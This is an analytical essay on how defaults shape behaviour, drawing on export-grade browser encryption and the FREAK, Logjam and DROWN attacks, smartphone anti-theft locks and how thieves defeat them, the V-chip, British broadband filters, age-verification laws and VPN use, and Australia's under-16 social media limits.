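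Netscape abandoned the weak edition almost at once and offered the 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*. This was to be expected, since the company had complained for years that the weak default lost it business. Once the rule that imposed a default is gone, a firm is unlikely to keep that default if it loses sales, at least in new products.

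In 1999 Netscape began offering existing users a 36-kilobyte file that raised the browser's 56-bit "international grade" encryption to 128 bits in seconds, which online banks increasingly required, according to American Banker's *In Brief*. Katz had mentioned a mail-order company, Omaha Steaks, that refused to sell over weaker connections. Most people would never have noticed the length of a key, but they would notice if their bank turned them away, so refusals pushed them towards the safer product.

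Websites took much longer to change. A connection can use only encryption that both ends support, so someone with a new browser still got weak encryption from an old server. Surveys of servers are therefore the best record of how the export default faded. Netcraft found in January 2000 that more than 40% of sites outside the United States offered only weak ciphers (methods of scrambling traffic). That July the security consultant Murray (2000), in a message to a cryptography mailing list, called 38% of the servers he had studied insecure, but that figure included servers with expired certificates or certificates that sites had issued to themselves. His *Changes In Deployment Of Cryptography, And Possible Causes* (2001) gives the more useful figure, that about 25% of more than 8,000 servers used only export-level keys and ciphers.

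| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Netcraft, first results | Non-American companies' sites without 128-bit encryption | about 67% |
| Netcraft, January 2000 | Sites outside the US offering only weak ciphers | over 40% |
| Murray, 2000 | Servers using only export-level keys and ciphers | about 25% |
| Netcraft, a few years after the change | Servers with short public keys | about 18% |
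| Netcraft, later | Sites that could use only a weak cipher | about 0.2% |

*The first figure is the remainder after the one in three that had 128-bit encryption. The last three rows are not limited to sites outside the US.*

These numbers aren't directly comparable. Murray's servers included American ones, which would lower his figure, and the 18% refers to the website's public key, which can be short even when the cipher is strong. But the share of foreign sites offering only weak encryption fell from more than 40% when the rule ended to a negligible level by the last survey.

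Netcraft's breakdown of short keys by country helps to separate the export rule's effect from ordinary neglect. American export law had never stopped anyone in the United States or Canada from using long keys, yet 15.1% of American sites and 13.5% of Canadian ones had short keys. The figure was 26.5% in Britain, 31.9% in Spain and 41.1% in France, which had its own restrictions on encryption until shortly before. If Britain would otherwise have matched the United States, the export limits accounted for about 11 percentage points of its share, some years after they had ended. That estimate may be too low, because some of the short keys in America could also have come from products weakened for export. It could be too high if British sites were slower to update for other reasons.

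According to Netcraft, weak keys lasted because site visitors couldn't see them. Browsers displayed the same padlock whatever the key length, so customers had nothing to complain about and site owners had little reason to act. Netcraft suggested that browsers should grade the connection instead. It credited the eventual disappearance of weak ciphers to practical attacks on them and to relaxed export rules, which let new products come with strong ciphers by default.

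### Weak ciphers in 2015

Servers that could use only weak encryption had nearly vanished, but a great many still accepted it on request. Netscape's engineers had designed SSL, the protocol that protected web connections, so that each browser and server first agreed on the best cipher both supported. American servers had to support the export ciphers to talk to foreign browsers. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these ciphers, but many operators and software makers left them in.

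In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack by someone positioned between the browser and the server, for example on a shared network. When the browser asks for a normal connection, the attacker changes the request to one for export encryption, and the server replies with a 512-bit RSA key. Modern browsers should have rejected such a key, but programming errors caused some, including Apple's Safari, to accept it. The attacker then factors the key and can read everything sent over the connection. Researchers factored such a key on rented computers in about seven and a half hours for $104, according to *Attack of the week*, and many servers kept using the same key until they restarted, so factoring one key would expose many visitors.

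On the day of the disclosure, 36.7% of websites with certificates that browsers trusted, or about five million sites, would accept export RSA, according to Adrian in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. The share was 6.5% a week later and 1.8% a year later. Most of the vulnerable sites appeared to belong to content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that serve web pages for other firms. This probably explains why the repair was so fast, since a few companies could change the setting for millions of sites whose owners had never thought about it.

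A second attack, Logjam, did the same to another method of agreeing on keys, called Diffie–Hellman. It exploited a flaw in the protocol rather than a programming error in the browser. About 8.5% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable, as were 3.4% of all sites with trusted certificates. The attack takes about a week of preparation for each large prime number a server uses, and then less than a minute per connection. Servers could have used different primes, but 82% of the vulnerable popular sites used the one that came with Apache, a widely used server program, so a week of preparation would have been enough to attack most of them.

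Websites were slower to protect themselves against a third attack, DROWN, which Adrian and others published in March 2016. It exploited servers that still supported a 1995 version of SSL, which also had export ciphers. On the day of disclosure 22% of trusted sites were vulnerable, and more than three weeks later 16% still were.

These figures count vulnerable servers, not attacks. The researchers demonstrated FREAK on the website of the National Security Agency, which had wanted the export limits, but they did not measure its use by criminals. The rule was not the only cause, since FREAK also depended on later errors in browser software. Adrian nevertheless argues that FREAK would never have existed if the government had lifted the regulations before Netscape drafted the version of SSL that became the basis for today's protocol.

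The formula for the harm a default averts leaves out this harm because it assumes that the default makes each use less harmful. Weak encryption made each use more harmful, because an American agency, or anyone else, could more easily read users' payments and messages. By June 1996 students in France and in Berkeley, California, had broken Netscape's 40-bit encryption. The harm fell mostly on users who kept the default, while banks and enthusiasts had avoided the weak encryption.

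The benefit to the government is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know how much foreign traffic the limits kept readable. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute forecast industry losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years and found "no discernible impact on national security", but outsiders could not easily detect an intelligence success. Judging by the surveys, the weak default probably helped the agencies a good deal if they wanted to read the traffic of ordinary companies and individuals. It probably helped less if they were after terrorists or hostile states, who were the most likely to have stopped using the default.

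### The default on telephones

The export rule affected Americans only indirectly, but the White House also tried more openly to choose their encryption. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a microchip that would strongly encrypt telephone calls but let the police decrypt them. Two federal agencies would each keep half of every chip's key and release the halves together when the police had legal authority to listen. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many telephones containing it that other buyers would follow, which is close to the tipping point Lessig later described.

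Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose Clipper, since the government held the keys. Katz made the same objection in 1996 to the plans that replaced Clipper, under which companies could export stronger encryption if they deposited the keys with an approved third party. She added that a criminal who had to use such a product could encrypt the message with PGP first. Officials conceded that drug cartels and terrorists would find other encryption for their internal messages, but replied that these groups also had to deal with banks and other businesses, which would be using the standard products. This reply has some force, since spammers similarly depended on other people's open mail servers. Katz thought that the police would learn much less from these dealings than from a telephone wiretap, and could often subpoena the records anyway.

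Clipper failed before anyone could test either side's argument. Only two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were favourable, and in a March 1994 poll 80% of Americans opposed it. That summer Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could disable police access while keeping the chip's strong encryption. The later plans failed too. Buyers were free to refuse, and hardly anyone wanted a product the government could eavesdrop on. Ordinary users had shown much less resistance to browsers with weak encryption, which they received without being asked.

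In September 2014 the companies changed the default themselves. Apple announced that phones running its new operating system would encrypt their contents by default, and Google announced the same for Android a few days later. James Comey, the director of the FBI, objected that this would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law", and he asked Congress to make companies keep a way in for investigators with a warrant. PGP had been available for 23 years and could encrypt a hard disk, but Kehl and colleagues report that Comey objected to *default* encryption, which he said could seriously hinder criminal investigations.

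Comey's complaint makes sense only if many of the people the police investigate keep their phones' default settings. That is likely for most crimes, since someone who steals a car or assaults a neighbour usually hasn't planned what will happen to his phone. It is much less likely for the terrorists and drug cartels that officials had cited in the 1990s, who could install other encryption software as soon as a law weakened the phones. He gave no figures for either group. Giving the police access would also have weakened the phones of people they would never investigate, and in 2014 most of those people would have known as little about it as Netscape's users knew about their 40-bit keys.

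## Anti-theft locks on smartphones

The Apple software that began encrypting phones by default in September 2014 also turned on an anti-theft lock by default. Owners, not thieves, choose a phone's settings, and most owners never think about them. Anti-theft locks are therefore a test of whether a default that ordinary people keep can change what determined thieves do.

Apple's anti-theft lock is called Activation Lock. An erased iPhone must contact Apple's servers before it will work again, and if the lock is on, the servers won't activate it until someone enters the password of the owner's Apple account. A thief who erases a stolen iPhone therefore can't sell it as an ordinary second-hand phone, and it is worth little except as parts. Google's equivalent on Android, factory reset protection, requires the previous owner's Google account.

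### What the laws added

In June 2013 officials including Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, and George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, began the Secure Our Smartphones campaign to press manufacturers to add a "kill switch" for stolen phones. London's mayor, Boris Johnson, joined that August. Apple released Activation Lock in September 2013, but owners had to turn it on until Apple made it the default a year later, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site.

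Minnesota passed the first kill-switch law in May 2014. Phones made from July 2015 onward must come with a free anti-theft function or "be capable of downloading" one (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Minnesota Statutes 2025*, 2025), a requirement almost any smartphone meets.

California's SB 962, which the governor signed that August, was stricter. Phones made from July 2015 and sold in the state had to include a lock that could withstand a hard reset, which returns a phone to its factory settings, according to Plural Policy's *Smartphones* (2014), a summary of the bill. Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017) requires only that the phone, during setup, "prompt an authorized user to enable" the lock, though people often describe the law as requiring it to be on by default. An owner who declined got no lock, so the rule was closer to the European choice screens than to a prescribed default.

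Apple's later figures give a rough idea of the difference. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Gary Davis, an Apple director, told British MPs that 91% of the company's UK users had Activation Lock in place. Only about 55% of users had turned on Stolen Device Protection, which Apple had asked everyone about but left off by default. That feature was also less convenient and had been available for only about a year, which probably explains part of the gap.

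Apple introduced its lock eleven months before the governor signed SB 962, and it had exceeded the law's requirements for ten months by the time the law took effect. Google and Microsoft said in June 2014, while the bill was still before the legislature, that they would follow Apple. MacTrast reported that Apple and other makers had already agreed among themselves to include anti-theft technology from July 2015. SB 962 used the same date and added a civil penalty for violations. The text of the law probably changed Apple's phones very little. The threat of a law may have had more effect, since the companies acted while three prominent officials were campaigning for one, but nobody can know what they would have done otherwise.

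The lock also spread beyond California. Netscape had made separate browsers for the United States and for other countries, but Apple switched the lock on everywhere. Britain reached 91% without a law of its own.

### Thefts after 2013

The campaign's officials were soon announcing large falls in theft. In June 2014 police compared the six months before Activation Lock with the six months after it, and reported that iPhone robberies had fallen by 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London, as AppAdvice's *Cases Of iPhone Theft In Some Cities Have Dropped* (2014) relates. Such a comparison sets one half of the year against the other, and street crime can vary with the season. The officials published fuller figures in February 2015, which CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reported for all three cities:

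| City | iPhones | All smartphones | All robberies and thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −40% | −27% | −22% |
| New York | −25% | −16% | – |
| London | – | −40% | – |

*The American figures compare 2014 with 2013. London's covers thefts from the person between October 2013 and October 2014.*

Schneiderman called the falls evidence that the strategy was working. He co-chaired the campaign with Gascón and Johnson, and their figures include no comparison with cities or periods in which phones had no lock. The last column of the table matters most, because robbery and theft of every kind were falling in San Francisco. If iPhone thefts had followed the general trend, there would have been 78 in 2014 for every 100 in 2013, but there were 60. The lock could therefore account for a fall of about 23%, rather than 40%. The same calculation for all smartphones gives about 6%. Both results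 are probably a little low, because the general trend includes the phone thefts.

Another possible cause of the gap between iPhones and other phones is that thieves switched targets. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported that thefts of Samsung products had risen as iPhone thefts fell. Schneiderman took this to mean that "criminals have learned to target devices without available kill switches". This is good evidence that thieves noticed the lock, but it also means that some of the fall in iPhone thefts came from thieves stealing other people's phones instead.

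The closest thing to an independent evaluation was a Wall Street Journal review. According to the telecoms site Commsrisk, it found that theft fell in some cities after kill switches arrived but not in others. In 2017 Gascón announced that smartphone robberies in San Francisco had halved since their 2013 peak, and credited SB 962. About half of that fall seems to have come by the end of 2014, before the law applied to any phones. MacSurfer noted that larceny of all kinds in the city also fell by 8% between 2015 and 2016. The lock probably reduced iPhone theft in its first year or two, but by much less than the officials implied.

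### Why phones without the lock gain too

Evidence for the mechanism comes from car theft. Lojack is a hidden transmitter that helps the police recover a stolen vehicle. Ayres and Levitt had earlier found that where Lojack arrived in the United States, car theft fell for everyone, including owners who hadn't bought it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, studied Mexican states where Ford fitted it to certain models and the public knew which ones. Thieves avoided those models, and cars without Lojack were stolen more often.

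Phones combine the two situations. A thief can see that a phone is an iPhone but can't see whether its owner has left the lock on. Suppose a gang gets £500 for a phone it can reactivate and £100 for one it has to break up. If nobody uses the lock, each stolen phone brings £500. If 91% of owners have the lock and nobody can break it, the average is

0.09 × £500 + 0.91 × £100 = £136.

The gang finds out which phones lack the lock only after stealing them, so the 9% of owners without it are as well protected as everyone else. The default thus gives people a benefit they never chose. The formula for the harm a default averts assumed that people who opt out go on doing harm. But an owner who turns off Activation Lock harms nobody directly and only slightly raises thieves' expected earnings.

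Anti-theft locks protect less when only one maker provides them, because thieves who can tell the brands apart can switch to another. Dion Price, whose company Trustonic sells phone-locking systems, told the MPs that when one company in a country adopts his system, thieves take six to nine months to move on to its competitors. He said theft falls only once the whole market has it. Price would profit if whole markets adopted it, but his account matches what happened to Samsung in 2014. This switching is also the best argument for SB 962, since Apple could protect only its own customers and a law could cover every maker at once.

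Katarina Zotovic, a digital-forensics analyst at the security firm S-RM, thought lower prices for stolen phones might not deter organised gangs, because a gang that wants a certain income might steal more phones to make up the difference. She thought the phones would have to lose almost all their value, which is difficult while a screen alone can sell for several hundred dollars.

### Stolen in London, used abroad

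In 2015 London officials said that phone theft had halved, sparing 20,000 victims a year (MacSurfer), which implies that about 20,000 thefts a year remained. In 2024 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies, about four times as many. The two counts may not cover the same offences, and more people now carry expensive phones. Even so, the lock was clearly no longer keeping theft down to its 2014 level.

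Police witnesses told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that about 80% of the phones reported stolen in London were made by Apple, although owners of expensive phones may be more likely to report a theft. Street gangs sold the phones to handlers for £300 to £400 each. The police had given Apple and Google the serial numbers of about 4,000 stolen devices to find out where the devices had reconnected, and concluded that about 75% of stolen phones went abroad, most often to Algeria or to China and Hong Kong. Around three-quarters of the exported phones the police could analyse were back in use.

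That last number is hard to explain if the lock worked. If stolen phones were as likely to have the lock as other iPhones, 91 of every 100 had it and 9 didn't. If thieves got 75 working again, at least 66 of those had the lock, so it failed on more than 70% of the phones that had it. This estimate is rough, since some of the phones ran Android and the police could trace only a sample. But at that rate, a stolen phone in the earlier example is worth £400 on average, not far below its value without a lock.

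Thieves got around the lock in several ways. Some watched people type their PINs in bars before stealing their phones, which gave them full control of them. Others used illicit software to reset stolen iPhones, according to GMX. A shop that handles stolen phones needs only a copy of such software to bypass the lock.

### The argument over blocking stolen phones

From October 2023 the Met asked Apple and Google to refuse their online services to any phone reported stolen, wherever it was, a remedy that didn't depend on the lock. The phones would be identified by IMEI, the serial number of a phone's modem. British networks already refuse service to IMEIs that owners have reported stolen, but the GSMA, the industry body that links the networks' lists, covers only about 10% of operators worldwide. Its coverage is poor in North Africa and the Far East, so thieves sent the phones there.

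Davis replied that the person reporting a phone stolen might not be its owner. He said that more than a thousand people a month impersonate Apple's customers to get their data or delete their accounts, sometimes for blackmail. He also thought that blocking IMEIs would do nothing about the trade in parts. Google's witness said that his company already blocked stolen phones through the owner's account, and that using the carriers' list would need agreement across the industry. The police answered the fraud objection by saying that Vodafone, which already blocks phones this way in Britain, had told them it saw no significant abuse, and that a company can reverse a mistaken block.

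MPs also suspected a financial motive, because a stolen phone that goes back into use can still earn money for Apple or Google, and the victim buys a replacement. Davis rejected this, and a company that sells security as a feature does have reasons to protect its customers. Either way, the companies had little incentive to repair the lock, because most owners couldn't tell it was failing until after a theft. Zotovic, who worked for neither side, expected the Met's proposal to help but not make a dramatic difference, since the makers already had locks based on online accounts.

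In March 2026 the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, issued an ultimatum, threatening to ask the government for a law. In June the Met and Apple agreed to share data on stolen phones, and Apple changed its security worldwide. That year Apple also turned on Stolen Device Protection by default. The feature delays changes to passwords and other security settings when a phone is away from its usual places. In 2025 Apple had told MPs that users needed to understand its drawbacks before enabling it. LBC's *'You need to give up'* reports Rowley as saying that the share of phones stolen in London that were reactivated abroad had fallen from around 80% to 20% or less. In the earlier example, that fall would cut a phone's average value from about £420 to £180.

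This is the case's strongest evidence that fixing a default changes what organised thieves can do, but it is provisional. Rowley was describing phones stolen shortly before he spoke, and some may still have been on their way to a buyer. Outsiders can't check the figures, and the Met has asked for a law that would make companies publish them.

The fall in thefts is weaker evidence because it began before Apple's change. Offences dropped to 71,867 in 2025, and the first eight months of 2026 had 39,793, down from 49,136 in the same months of 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). Meanwhile, the police had been making hundreds of arrests and using drones, fast electric bikes and live facial recognition. There were still more offences in August 2026 (3,963) than in August 2022 (3,311).

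More than a decade after Apple introduced the lock, nine in ten British iPhone users still had this default turned on. It deterred thieves for a few years at most before they found ways to defeat it. Price told the MPs that California's law had at first cut the crime by about half, and that the effect "petered out gradually" because nobody was in charge of keeping the system working. He gave no data, and his company sells that kind of upkeep, but London's experience fits his explanation. SB 962 specified what a new phone had to contain, but the weakness in London was in keeping the lock ahead of people paid to break it.

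By October 2026 the Met was seeing thieves contact their victims while posing as trusted organisations, or threaten them, to get the passwords that unlock the phones. This can work against any lock the owner can open, but it takes time and a cooperative or frightened victim for each phone, whereas a handler could use the illicit software on a whole box of phones.

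## Broadband filters and age checks to protect children

A parent or a company sets filters that restrict a child, much as a phone's owner sets Activation Lock to stop a thief. Some filters reached people's homes switched on and others switched off, so they are a good test of how much the default matters. Age checks on websites came later. Visitors cannot switch them off, so anyone who wants to avoid them must go to another site or hide where the connection comes from. Recent data from the United States, Britain and Australia give some idea of how many people do so.

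### The V-chip

Since January 2000, American law has required a V-chip in every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more. Broadcasters send a rating with each programme, and the chip blocks programmes with ratings a parent has ruled out. It blocks nothing until a parent sets it. *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (Figliola, 2007), a briefing for Congress, reports that many people in the television industry opposed the chip because they feared losing viewers and advertising.

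Few parents used the V-chip. In 2001, 40% of American parents owned a television with one, but only 17% of those owners, or 7% of all parents, used it, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001). More than half of the owners did not know they had one. By the foundation's 2004 survey of 1,001 parents, *Parents, Media and Public Policy*, use had risen to 15% of all parents, as Figliola reports. Among parents who knew they had a V-chip, 42% used it. These figures imply that only about 36% of parents knew they had a chip, more than four years after it became compulsory.

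Jordan and Woodard (2003), in *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use*, tested whether lack of knowledge was the main obstacle to using the V-chip. They gave 110 Philadelphia families with children aged 7 to 10 a new television with the chip, and hid the purpose of the study. They taught 58 randomly chosen mothers to program the chip and explained the ratings to them. The other 52 got only a quick tour of the set's features. A year later, 77 families had never used the chip, 24 had tried it but had it switched off, and nine had it on. The lesson helped a little. Of the families who got it, 36% tried the chip, compared with 23% of the others.

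The chip was awkward to use. Parents had to work through at least five menus, which disappeared if they were slow, and then lock the settings with a password. Several families missed the last step, so their settings had no effect. But some parents didn't want the chip. Of the families who never tried it, 32% said they didn't need it and another 23% trusted their children to choose sensibly.

The researchers then programmed the chip themselves for 28 families, following each parent's wishes, and asked the families to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, and 16 of them said they were very likely to keep using it. But most had blocked only programmes rated for adults or for over-14s, so the children's favourite programmes generally got through. The mothers liked the chip because it could stop a child coming across unsuitable programmes while changing channels.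 However, they pointed out that a child who wanted to watch a blocked programme could use another television, and the average family had four.

So the V-chip's *k*, the cut in harm per use, was probably small for what these children usually watched. If televisions had been sold with the chip switched on, many more than 8% of homes would have used it, but the effect on viewing would have depended on which ratings manufacturers set it to block. In 2007 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, concluded that the chip had limited effect in protecting children from violent programmes.

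### Filters on British broadband

In July 2013 the British government announced an agreement with BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, the country's four largest fixed-line internet providers. Each promised to offer new customers a filter by the end of that year, according to SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014). The filter would work on the home connection itself, so that it covered every device using that connection. Customers would face an "unavoidable choice" about it when they signed up. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported on the results in 2014 and 2015:

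| Provider | New customers who took the filter, 2014 report | All customers with a filter on, 2015 report |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 5% | 6% |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Virgin Media | 4.3% | 12% |

The 2014 figures come from ISPreview's *UK ISP Adult Internet Website Blocking Report Finds Limited Take-up* (2014) and the later ones from the BBC's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom*. The columns cover different groups of people, so TalkTalk's lower figure in 2015 doesn't necessarily mean that customers were switching the filter off.

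Sky is the best case to study because it offered the same filter first as an opt-in and then on by default. It launched the filter, Broadband Shield, in November 2013, and a year later only 3% of its existing customers had turned it on, according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer. In January 2015 Sky emailed customers who had joined before the launch to ask whether they wanted the filter, and switched it on for those who ignored the email. Of the customers given this choice, 62% kept some form of parental control. Sky did not assign customers at random, but the jump from 3% to 62% is too large to attribute to anything except the change of method.

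Sky's switch therefore changed the outcome for about 59 customers in 100, while 38 rejected it. According to the price-comparison site Choose, 30 of those 38 turned the filter off and 8 moved to a setting that blocks only malicious software and fraudulent sites. (Choose also gives TalkTalk's and Virgin's 2015 figures the other way round from the BBC.) Only 1% of those who kept the controls made them stricter. Sky described the result as "significantly higher engagement than any other broadband provider", although most of the customers it was describing had not answered an email.

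TalkTalk credited its 36% take-up to an option that was already ticked, which many customers left ticked, according to another BBC report in the News Sniffer archive. But a government press notice, *Parents unaware of internet filters says report*, had said that all four firms would pre-select the filter, so that a customer who just clicked "next" would get it. If they all did, the tick cannot explain why TalkTalk's take-up was seven times BT's. TalkTalk had also offered its filter since May 2011, well before the others, and may have attracted families who wanted one. About 65% of Virgin's new customers never saw the choice, mainly because of what its installation engineers did when they set up the connection.

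These numbers are for households, many of which have no children, so they do not show how many children the filters protected. Sky's 62%, for example, would include a childless couple who never noticed the filter. Ofcom also did not assess whether the filters worked.

In July 2016 Sky began switching its filter on for every new customer. The first time anyone in the house tries to open a blocked site, Sky invites the account holder to change the setting or turn it off (Sky, 2016). This makes the filter easy for the account holder to turn off and much harder for a child. Age checks also try to treat adults and children differently, but they require adults to prove their age.

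### American age checks and the sites without them

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial amount of adult content to verify visitors' ages, using a government identity document or a commercial checking service. Seventeen other states had passed similar laws by early 2025. Some large sites ignored these laws, so visitors who did not want to prove their age could use those sites instead.

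In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) estimated how many people made that move. They used Google Trends, which records how popular a search term is in each state over time, to track searches for the largest site that complied, the largest that didn't, VPNs (services that make a connection appear to come from somewhere else) and adult content in general. They compared each state that had a law with a weighted mix of states that didn't, choosing the weights so that the mix matched the state's searches before the law. The estimated effect is the gap that opened afterwards. They registered the method before doing the analysis, and repeated it under many reasonable choices to see whether the result depended on any one of them.

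Three months after the laws, searches for the main compliant site were 51% lower than the comparison predicted, and searches for the main non-compliant site were 48.1% higher. Searches for VPNs also rose. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), extends the study to more than 20 states.

The fall and the rise are similar in percentage terms, but the rival may have gained fewer searches than the compliant site lost. If the compliant site had 100 searches before the law and its rival had 60, the first would lose 51 and the second would gain 29, a little over half of the loss. The other users might have gone to smaller sites, used a VPN or given up. People also reach sites without searching for their names, and searches made through a VPN may count towards another state.

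In some places the compliant site did not check ages at all. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, has withdrawn from some of the markets that adopted these laws, according to Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements* (2026). A site that blocks a whole state complies with its law, but adults there can't use the site even if they are willing to prove their age. The study may therefore overstate how many people would leave a site because of an age check alone.

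Even so, the search-engine experiments could not provide this evidence, because they made a product worse without refusing any requests. When the leading site asked for identification or stopped serving users, searches for it halved within three months. Users could easily find a comparable rival that was free and needed no skill to use. People were much more likely to stay with the defaults on their phones and browsers, but nothing had blocked them from getting what they wanted.

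Google Trends cannot separate children's searches from adults', and most of these searchers were probably adults. The laws aimed to stop children seeing pornography, so evidence that adults moved from sites with age checks to sites without them shows displacement but is little help in judging whether the laws achieved that aim.

### Why adults would rather not be checked

Concerns about privacy and free speech give law-abiding adults a reason to bypass age checks. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, has told regulators that such rules could make surveillance a normal condition of taking part in life online. An adult who agrees, or who just dislikes giving a pornography site his driving licence, has as much reason as a curious 15-year-old to look for a site without checks. An essay from the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues that because minors are especially good at using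 VPNs, the laws may restrict adults' constitutional right to speech more than they restrict children's access. It adds that some VPNs, especially free ones, carry their own privacy and security risks.

An experiment presented at a 2026 conference of USENIX, an association of computing researchers, suggests that companies can't reduce this loss by promising not to misuse the data. The researchers recruited people through online advertisements, mostly on Reddit, and studied whether they would go through an age check to reach R-rated romantic media. The method of checking changed people's decisions, but messages such as "Your data will be used only for age verification" did not. The final survey was completed by 881 people, about 94 in each version, so the experiment could have missed small effects, and people who click on Reddit advertisements are not typical of the public. But if the result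 is right, a government that wants fewer adults to leave should focus more on which document or camera a check requires than on the wording beside it.

When many adults avoid age checks, their demand supports more unchecked sites and makes VPNs better known, and children can use both to get around the checks. The British government considered banning VPNs but decided against it because they have legitimate uses in privacy and security, Biometric Update reports. The government instead told platforms to detect and prevent circumvention by underage users.

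### Britain since July 2025

Britain's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to use "highly effective" age checks since July 2025. A year later, the ten most popular sites all had them, according to Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children*. Assodigitale's *Regno Unito, aumentano i controlli sull'età online* adds that 64 of the top hundred had them and that ten services had blocked British visitors. On 32 services that Ofcom examined, people completed 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The same person may have completed several checks, but many people evidently accept a check rather than go elsewhere.

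Ofcom found that many sites with age checks lost traffic sharply, while some without them gained. Aylo says that visits to Pornhub from Britain fell by 77%, and cites Ofcom data showing that VPN use almost doubled, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* (2026). The 77% probably overstates how many people stopped visiting, because someone using a VPN appears to come from another country. Aylo also wants governments to put the checks in phones and computers instead of on its sites, so it has a reason to stress the present system's flaws.

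Unlike most of the rules in earlier cases, this one covers every supplier, so Ofcom has to deal with many small sites, whereas the European Commission had one browser screen to inspect. By July 2026, Ofcom had opened 23 investigations covering 88 services. One investigation ended with a £600,000 fine on Fapello, which had no adequate check from July to November 2025. The site then introduced a check, withdrew it and finally blocked British visitors in January 2026. Visitors can switch to another site in seconds during the months each case takes.

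Many of those visitors depend on a search engine. Ofcom found that 33% of the results on Google's first page, and 54% on Bing's, led to pornography sites without checks or other protections. Aylo told Parliament that in June 2026 seven of the top ten results for "free porn" were sites that ignored the law. The Act does not require search engines to check ages, but Google and Bing are now working with Ofcom to make these sites harder to find. This could do more than fining the sites one at a time, because most people keep the search engine they start with, and few people leaving the checked sites will move to unchecked ones that are hard to find.

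### Children who stumble and children who search

Defenders of filters often say that filters protect children who might come across pornography by accident, even if determined teenagers get round them. The mothers in Philadelphia saw the V-chip the same way. The claim about filters is plausible but hard to test, because most studies count visits or searches without recording why people made them.

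Ofcom comes closest to measuring the bypass rate. It monitored the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% had visited a pornography service. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and the other half visited at least one without. The bypass rate is therefore 4% of all the children monitored, or about half of those who visited a pornography service, and advocates on either side can accurately cite the figure that suits them.

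Ofcom says 87% of visits lasted under 30 seconds and 65% under 10 seconds, and it concludes that age checks effectively deter children who "attempt" to access pornography. A ten-second visit could be a child turned away at an age check, but it could equally be one who clicked the wrong link and left at once, and the log would be the same. Ofcom gives no matching figures from before July 2025, when such visits might already have been short. Better evidence of intent is that children who reached sites without age checks often came through a search engine. People who arrive from a search were usually looking for something, although a 9-year-old's search may have had nothing to do with sex.

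The monitoring also stopped at 14, just before the ages when one would expect the most determined searching. Assodigitale reports that more than 10% of 15- to 17-year-olds used three popular dating services in December 2025 despite their age checks.

Asking children directly is another way to learn about motive. The charity Internet Matters surveyed them soon after the rules began, and Biometric Update's *Opinions on UK Online Safety Act emphasize importance of enforcement* reports that 46% thought age checks easy to get past and 17% thought them difficult. A third said they had got past one, but this apparently includes typing a false birthday into a box, which is not a highly effective check. Even so, a child who admits lying about his age shows that he wanted to get in.

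Children also encounter harmful material in places that age checks on pornography sites don't cover. The law has required leading firms to protect children from this material since July 2025. In October 2026 Ofcom reported no significant change in the share of children who had encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the new duties, according to Nation.Cymru's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*. Ofcom's evidence included a survey of children aged 8 to 17, and its definition of harmful content covers violence, hatred and suicide material as well as pornography. Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms* reports that Ofcom repeatedly named personalised feeds, such as those on TikTok and Instagram, as a way children came across such material, including graphic pornography. Children don't ask for what appears in these feeds,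 so the default that matters to them is what the platform recommends, which leading firms control. Ofcom did find reductions on some services, including YouTube and Pinterest, and its review ended before it put more pressure on the largest platforms in spring 2026.

### Australia's limits for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Within about three months, the platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted 4.7 million accounts, according to Social Media Today's *70% of teens in Australia still access social media despite bans*. The national regulator, eSafety, has noted that one child may have several accounts, so this figure is not a count of children.

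Its own evaluation followed children instead of accounts. eSafety (2026) surveyed 4,121 pairs of parent and child in November and December 2025, just before the law took effect, and some of the same families again the following March and April. Given, in *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban*, puts the follow-up sample at 803 children aged 10 to 15 with their parents. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* gives the main results:

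| | Before the law | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using a restricted platform | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children with a Facebook account | 12.4% | 11.2% |

About a fifth of the children who had an account lost it or gave it up. Use fell much less, partly because the law concerns accounts and a child can watch YouTube without one. The law applied everywhere, so eSafety had no unaffected children for comparison. The children in the follow-up were a few months older, and children normally use more social media as they get older, so the law's effect may be slightly larger than the table suggests. It may instead be smaller if some children were less willing to admit to using a platform that could no longer legally give them an account.

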